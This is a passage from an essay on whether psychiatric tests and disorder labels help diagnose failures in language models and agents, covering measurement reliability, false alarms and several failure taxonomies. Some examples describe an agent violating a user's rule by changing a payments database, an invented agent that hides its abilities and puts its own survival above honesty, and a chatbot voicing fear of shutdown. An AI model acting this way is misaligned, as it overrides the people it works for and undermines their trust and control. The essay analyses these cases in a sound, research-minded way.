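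A model can pass the recovery check and still give a real person a different score two weeks later. When 115 of the participants repeated the tasks after 14 days, the average reliability of the parameters was 0.43, where 1 means perfect agreement. With that reliability, people who score one standard deviation above average the first time would score, on average, only 0.43 standard deviations above it the second time. The average reliability rose to 0.64 when Pike and colleagues fitted both sessions together, which allows for the uncertainty in each estimate. In one task, three of the four parameters had a reliability of about zero by either method.

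Other studies report a similar range. *Test-retest reliability of behavioral and computational measures of advice taking under volatility* found reliability below 0.5 for most parameters of a belief-updating model. *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of motivation* found correlations above 0.5 and often above 0.7. The correlations were lowest for parameters that had been recovered poorly in simulation.

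Simple counts can be more reliable than fitted parameters. In the information-gathering task of *Boosting Serotonin Increases Information Gathering by Reducing Subjective Cognitive Costs*, the number of draws people made before deciding had a reliability of 0.92 over a week, while the reliabilities of the model's parameters ranged from 0.43 to 0.76. *Test-Retest Reliability of Two Computationally-Characterised Affective Bias Tasks* found the same pattern. The parameters may help more to explain why people behave as they do, but they distinguish one person from another less reliably.

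Parameters with the same name can also measure different things in different tasks. Two of the five tasks that Pike and colleagues used had a learning rate, and people who learned quickly in one did not reliably learn quickly in the other. The parameters that agreed best across tasks measured how consistently people chose the option they valued more, but their correlation was only about 0.35 after allowing for noise. Grouping the parameters by task fitted the data better than grouping them by what they were supposed to measure, though neither grouping fitted well.

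Correlations with symptoms were around 0.1 and appeared in only two of the tasks. Unreliable measurement weakens such correlations, but it probably doesn't fully explain why these were so low. If reliability is 0.43 for the parameter and 0.9 for the questionnaire, correcting for both raises a correlation of 0.1 to only 0.16.

### What the two-step task can say about one person

The two-step task, which estimates how much a person plans, has a better record than many. In *Model-Based Planning Deficits in Compulsivity Are Linked to Faulty Neural Representations*, planning scores from two halves of the same data correlated at 0.71, which shows consistency within a session but not from one month to the next. The link between compulsivity and less planning has also recurred in several samples, including 110 people retested in *Comparison of the Association Between Goal-Directed Planning and Self-reported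 Compulsivity*.

The link between poor planning and compulsivity is too weak to diagnose anyone. *Compulsivity is linked to reduced adolescent development of goal-directed control* tested more than 500 young people twice and found correlations of −0.11 and −0.18 between planning scores and compulsivity. Even at −0.18, using a person's planning score to guess whether they are more compulsive than average would give the right answer only about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

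The usual way of scoring the task can also make learners that cannot plan look like planners. Researchers usually look at how often players repeat their first choice. A planner tends to repeat it when the usual transition leads to a reward or when a rare one does not. Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), in *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results*, simulated learners that could not plan and found that a small change to the task made them produce this pattern.

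The changed task let one screen pay out 80% of the time and the other 20%. Suppose the left picture usually leads to the better screen. A learner that only repeats rewarded choices will come to prefer the left picture. If it has tried both pictures equally often, 80% of its trials with a usual transition and a reward began with the left picture, as did 80% of those with a rare transition and no reward. For the other two kinds of trial, the figure is 20%. Because the learner prefers left, it repeats its choice more often after the first two kinds of trial, and the standard analysis would wrongly count this as planning. Adding the learner's choice and the final screen to the analysis removes the error.

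People can also seem to plan less than they do. When Hare and Feher da Silva (2020) gave participants more detailed instructions in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, the participants' choices became mainly model-based, with little or no simple model-free influence. *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?* explains that participants often misunderstand how the task works. Someone who plans carefully but misunderstands the task can look partly driven by habit. Compulsive people's low scores might therefore reflect a misunderstanding of the task instead of a failure to plan.

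Both errors could easily occur with a language model, because an experimenter has to rewrite the task as text. The experimenter should first test the new version on a simple program that cannot plan, to check that the program scores as a non-planner. The experimenter should also ask the model to estimate the transitions, as with human players.

### Haste and general ability

A test meant to detect a specific fault may mostly measure general ability. Tripoli, Quattrone and colleagues (2021), in *Jumping to conclusions, general intelligence, and psychosis liability*, gave a 60:40 version of the beads task to 817 people in a first episode of psychosis and 1,294 controls. Patients decided sooner than controls, but IQ statistically accounted for 79% of the difference. Among the patients, deciding early was unrelated to delusions.

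Genetic data showed the same pattern. People with more of the gene variants associated with higher IQ asked for more beads, while variants associated with schizophrenia had no clear effect. The study can't show that lower ability causes the haste, since psychosis may lower IQ scores. Ability also doesn't fully explain the haste, because controls who decided sooner reported more psychotic-like experiences even after the researchers adjusted for IQ.

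Earlier reviews disagree about whether the bias is specific to delusions. *Fast and slow thinking in distressing delusions* describes a review of 61 studies that concluded it probably is. Tripoli and colleagues read most of the meta-analyses as showing a clear link with psychosis but only a weak one with delusions.

Diagnostic tests of AI models should therefore compare models of similar ability. A small language model may do badly on the beads task because it does badly on most reasoning tasks. Calling it prone to delusion would then add no information beyond its ordinary benchmark scores.

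Psychiatrists do not appear to use any computational test for routine diagnosis, which is unsurprising given these results. In 2025, Halassa and colleagues still described treatment guided by such models as something to develop. They noted that researchers using the successful models had mostly fitted them to patients' behaviour and then found which parameters best separated the groups, without drawing strong conclusions about mechanism. In 2026, Pike and colleagues advised researchers to check their tasks and models for reliability early in development.

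### What repeated testing can fix in a machine

Unreliable measurement is easier to deal with in language models than in patients. If the differences between sessions are random, averaging ten sessions raises a reliability of 0.43 to 0.88. A patient who did the beads task ten times would get bored and remember the jars, but a language model can do it ten or a thousand times with no memory of earlier sessions.

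Averaging over random draws does not help when the result depends on the wording, as it did in Li and colleagues' coin-toss experiment. So an experimenter should vary the wording and the task as well as the random draw, and report how much the result changes.

### When the fault is rare

Even a reliable test can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a detector catches 90% of faulty runs (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 95% of sound ones (its specificity). If 1% of runs are faulty, 10,000 runs give these results:

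| | Faulty runs | Sound runs |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 495 |
| No alarm | 10 | 9,405 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms, about 15%, are correct. For half of them to be correct, the detector would need a specificity of about 99.1%.

A second test can help if it makes different mistakes. If it is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, it will confirm 81 of the 90 correct alarms and only about 25 of the false ones, so about 77% of the runs flagged by both tests will be faulty. But requiring both tests to flag a run means that 19 of the 100 faulty runs will be missed, up from 10. If the same harmless feature, such as a writing style, triggers both tests, the second will remove fewer false alarms.

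The detector is much more useful when there is already another sign of a problem. If perhaps 20% of the runs that users complain about have the fault, 82% of the detector's alarms on those runs would be correct. Psychiatric tests of agents are therefore better suited to investigating known failures than to screening every run, as the loop monitor's false alarms also suggest.

### A manual with 32 disorders

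A person can also assign a label after reading a description of a failure. In *Psychopathia Machinalis*, Watson and Hessami (2025) propose 32 disorders for AI systems, in seven groups based on what the failure concerns, such as knowledge, reasoning, values or the use of tools. Each disorder has criteria, a presumed cause, a human analogue and suggested remedies. "Obsessive-Computational Disorder", for instance, means getting stuck in needless loops of reasoning. Watson and Hessami stress that the comparison with mental illness is an analogy and does not imply that machines suffer.

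Twelve volunteers tested the labels on 20 short descriptions of real incidents, choosing one of three possible disorders for each. On average, they chose the group's most common answer 83.8% of the time. This figure overstates their agreement, because each person's answer helped determine which was most common. Twelve people guessing at random would match the group's most common answer about 48% of the time.

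For one pair of self-described experts, the study also reports Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The raters' kappa was 0.70. If chance agreement was one in three, they agreed on about 16 of the 20 incidents. This is respectable, but choosing from three options is easier than choosing from 32. Some descriptions also revealed the answer. In one, researchers had concluded that a model "lies about its own reasoning", and one of the options was explained as lying about its own reasoning process.

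The volunteers could agree on a label even when it revealed little about the cause. One incident was a caching error that showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. It is labelled "Cross-Session Context Shunting", although the paper lists the cause as an implementation bug and excludes simple bugs from its definition of a disorder. Other incidents included faulty trading code that cost the firm Knight Capital $440 million in 45 minutes, and an engineer's founding of a church to worship AI, which is not AI behaviour.

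The proposed treatments are named after five kinds of psychotherapy. The machine version of cognitive behavioural therapy is to look for contradictions in the model's reasoning as it writes, then train it on corrected reasoning. Watson and Hessami recommend this for Obsessive-Computational Disorder, among other disorders, but leave testing all the treatments to future work.

It is doubtful that a diagnostic label identifies the right treatment. An agent that keeps rerunning a test may need a shorter record or a corrected memory file, and its reasoning may contain no contradiction in either case.

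### Hallucination and confabulation

The psychiatric term that engineers use most is "hallucination", usually for a false statement by a chatbot. De Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* that this is a poor choice. A person who hallucinates perceives something that isn't there, whereas a chatbot that invents a reference has not misperceived anything. They prefer "confabulation", the term for false memories that people produce to fill gaps, without meaning to deceive. Confabulation is common in dementia and in Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder.

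They think the term "hallucination" fits speech-recognition systems better. OpenAI's Whisper sometimes transcribes words that nobody spoke, especially during silence or unclear speech. People also become more likely to hear voices as their hearing worsens. Each decibel of hearing loss multiplies the odds by 1.02, so a loss of 30 decibels raises them by about 80%.

The resemblance is in the behaviour, but De Boer and colleagues describe the mechanisms as "fundamentally different". For example, the text Whisper invents and the voices people hallucinate are both often violent or abusive, but Whisper's text comes from patterns in its training data, not from fear or a failure to recognise inner speech as its own.

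The distinction can still point to a repair. A system that invents words during silence may need cleaner audio or a better estimate of its confidence, while a chatbot that lacks a fact may need a source to consult. De Boer and colleagues also separate confabulation from being misinformed, as when a chatbot repeats a false claim from its training text. An engineer could check which has happened by asking the same question twenty times in new conversations. A model filling a gap will often invent different answers, while one that has learned a false claim should tend to repeat it.

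De Boer and colleagues offer no data on whether people can apply their diagnostic terms consistently. Describing the faults as "missing fact", "unclear audio" or "false training data" would lead to the same repairs. They liken looking up sources and checking one model against another to the reality testing that therapists teach, but engineers were already using both methods.

### Classifications without disease names

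Zhang and colleagues use a two-layer framework to trace a behaviour to its source. The foundational layer covers what the agent can represent, remember and notice. The other layer covers what shapes how the agent uses those abilities, such as its role, objectives and rules. If a medical agent serves some groups of patients badly because of what its training data left out, a rule about its answers may make those answers look acceptable without removing the distortion. Zhang and colleagues therefore want developers to find the source before they choose a repair.

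That is the right order, but two layers are too few to choose most repairs. The boundary between them is also unclear, because the framework puts the context window (the limited text an agent can read at once) in the foundational layer but the length of the context among the conditions that shape behaviour. If an agent loses an early instruction because its context is full, two careful engineers could assign the fault to different layers. Zhang and colleagues do not report testing whether engineers would agree.

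In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) started from Failure Mode and Effects Analysis, a standard engineering method for listing the ways a process or design can fail. They sorted agents' failures on long tasks into seven categories: changes in the environment, misread instructions, false assumptions, planning errors, accumulated errors, forgotten constraints and limited memory.

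Two experts who labelled the same 40 failures agreed with a kappa of 0.61. A language model that did the same task reached a kappa of 0.84 with one human rater. The model can therefore imitate a rater well, but this doesn't show that the rater's labels were correct. Wang and colleagues allow one failure to belong to several categories, so the labels describe contributing problems rather than a single diagnosis.

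Their two memory categories show how a plain label can correspond to a mechanism. Suppose a user tells an agent never to change the payments database, and hours later the agent changes it. The category is limited memory if the instruction has dropped out of the context, or a forgotten constraint if the instruction is still there but the agent ignored it. An engineer can tell which by reading the context, and a larger context window would help only in the first case.

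Non-psychiatric categories explain an agent's failures no better than psychiatric ones do. Wang and colleagues classify an agent that keeps clicking a broken button under "accumulated errors", but this label doesn't show whether the agent believes the button will work, is copying its own recent actions, or cannot stop. Similarly, the label "false assumption" doesn't explain why the agent assumed something false.

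| Classification | Agreement between raters | What the categories follow | Does the label predict the repair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Psychopathia Machinalis* | κ = 0.70 for one pair, choosing from three options | Mainly visible behaviour | Treatments proposed, not tested |
| Hallucination and confabulation | Not reported | Behaviour, partly the missing or unclear input | Repairs suggested, not tested |
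| Two-layer framework | Not reported | Source of the behaviour, in broad terms | Kind of repair suggested, not tested |
| Long-horizon categories | κ = 0.61 for two people | A mixture of stages, mistakes and mechanisms | Repairs suggested, not tested |

### Testing whether a label improves the repair

The missing experiment would be straightforward to run on AI agents. Engineers could label a set of failures, copy each failing agent, and try each repair on a separate copy. The labels are useful if choosing repairs by label fixes more failures than giving every agent the one repair that works best overall.

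In a hypothetical set of 100 failures, 60 have cause X and 40 have cause Y. One repair fixes 80% of the X failures and 20% of the Y failures, and another does the reverse. Using the first repair on every failure would fix 56. Choosing the repair according to the diagnosed cause would fix 80 if every diagnosis were right, and 65 if 75% were right. If fewer than 60% were right, engineers would fix more failures by ignoring the diagnoses and always using the first repair.

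The comparison can also show that a distinction is true but unnecessary. Repeating the rule about the payments database before every action might work whether the agent had lost the rule or ignored it. If so, an engineer who only wants to protect the database doesn't need to find out which happened.

### The case for psychiatric names, and against them

The best argument for psychiatric labels is that they come with tests. The label "compulsion" led researchers to outcome devaluation, a test that makes an action's result worthless. It can distinguish an agent that acts because it wants the result from one that cannot stop. An engineer who logged the behavior as "repeated action" might not have thought of this test. Psychiatric labels can also draw engineers' attention to faults they do not expect. For example, the idea of a shared delusion suggests studying the user and the chatbot together,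 because each reply may look harmless alone.

Watson and Hessami add that psychiatrists are used to dealing with problems that cause other problems. In their invented example, an agent wrongly connects harmless questions with being shut down, starts avoiding those questions, hides that it can answer them, and eventually values its own survival over honesty. Someone who corrected only the dishonesty would miss the original mistake. This is a good reason to trace a failure back to its start, though engineers also try to do that in fault analysis.

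The names also imply more than the evidence supports. *Psychopathia Machinalis* lists "Existential Anxiety" for systems that express fear of being shut down, and one of its examples is Google's LaMDA chatbot, which compared being turned off to death. A chatbot can write such a sentence because people have written many like it. The label may lead readers to treat the sentence as a report of suffering, despite the paper's warning. Other entries suggest bad character, with descriptions such as "plays dumb" and "evil twin".

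A disease name can also lead people to stop investigating too early because it sounds like an explanation. For example, "Cross-Session Context Shunting" describes a leak between sessions but doesn't identify the cache behind it, which an engineer needs to know about to stop the leak.

Engineers can use psychiatry's tests without using its names for disorders. For example, an engineer could use outcome devaluation and report that the agent reran its test in 41 of 50 trials after learning that nobody needed the result, while an identical copy without the long session did so in three. A colleague could repeat the experiment, dispute the finding, or try a fix and run the experiment again.
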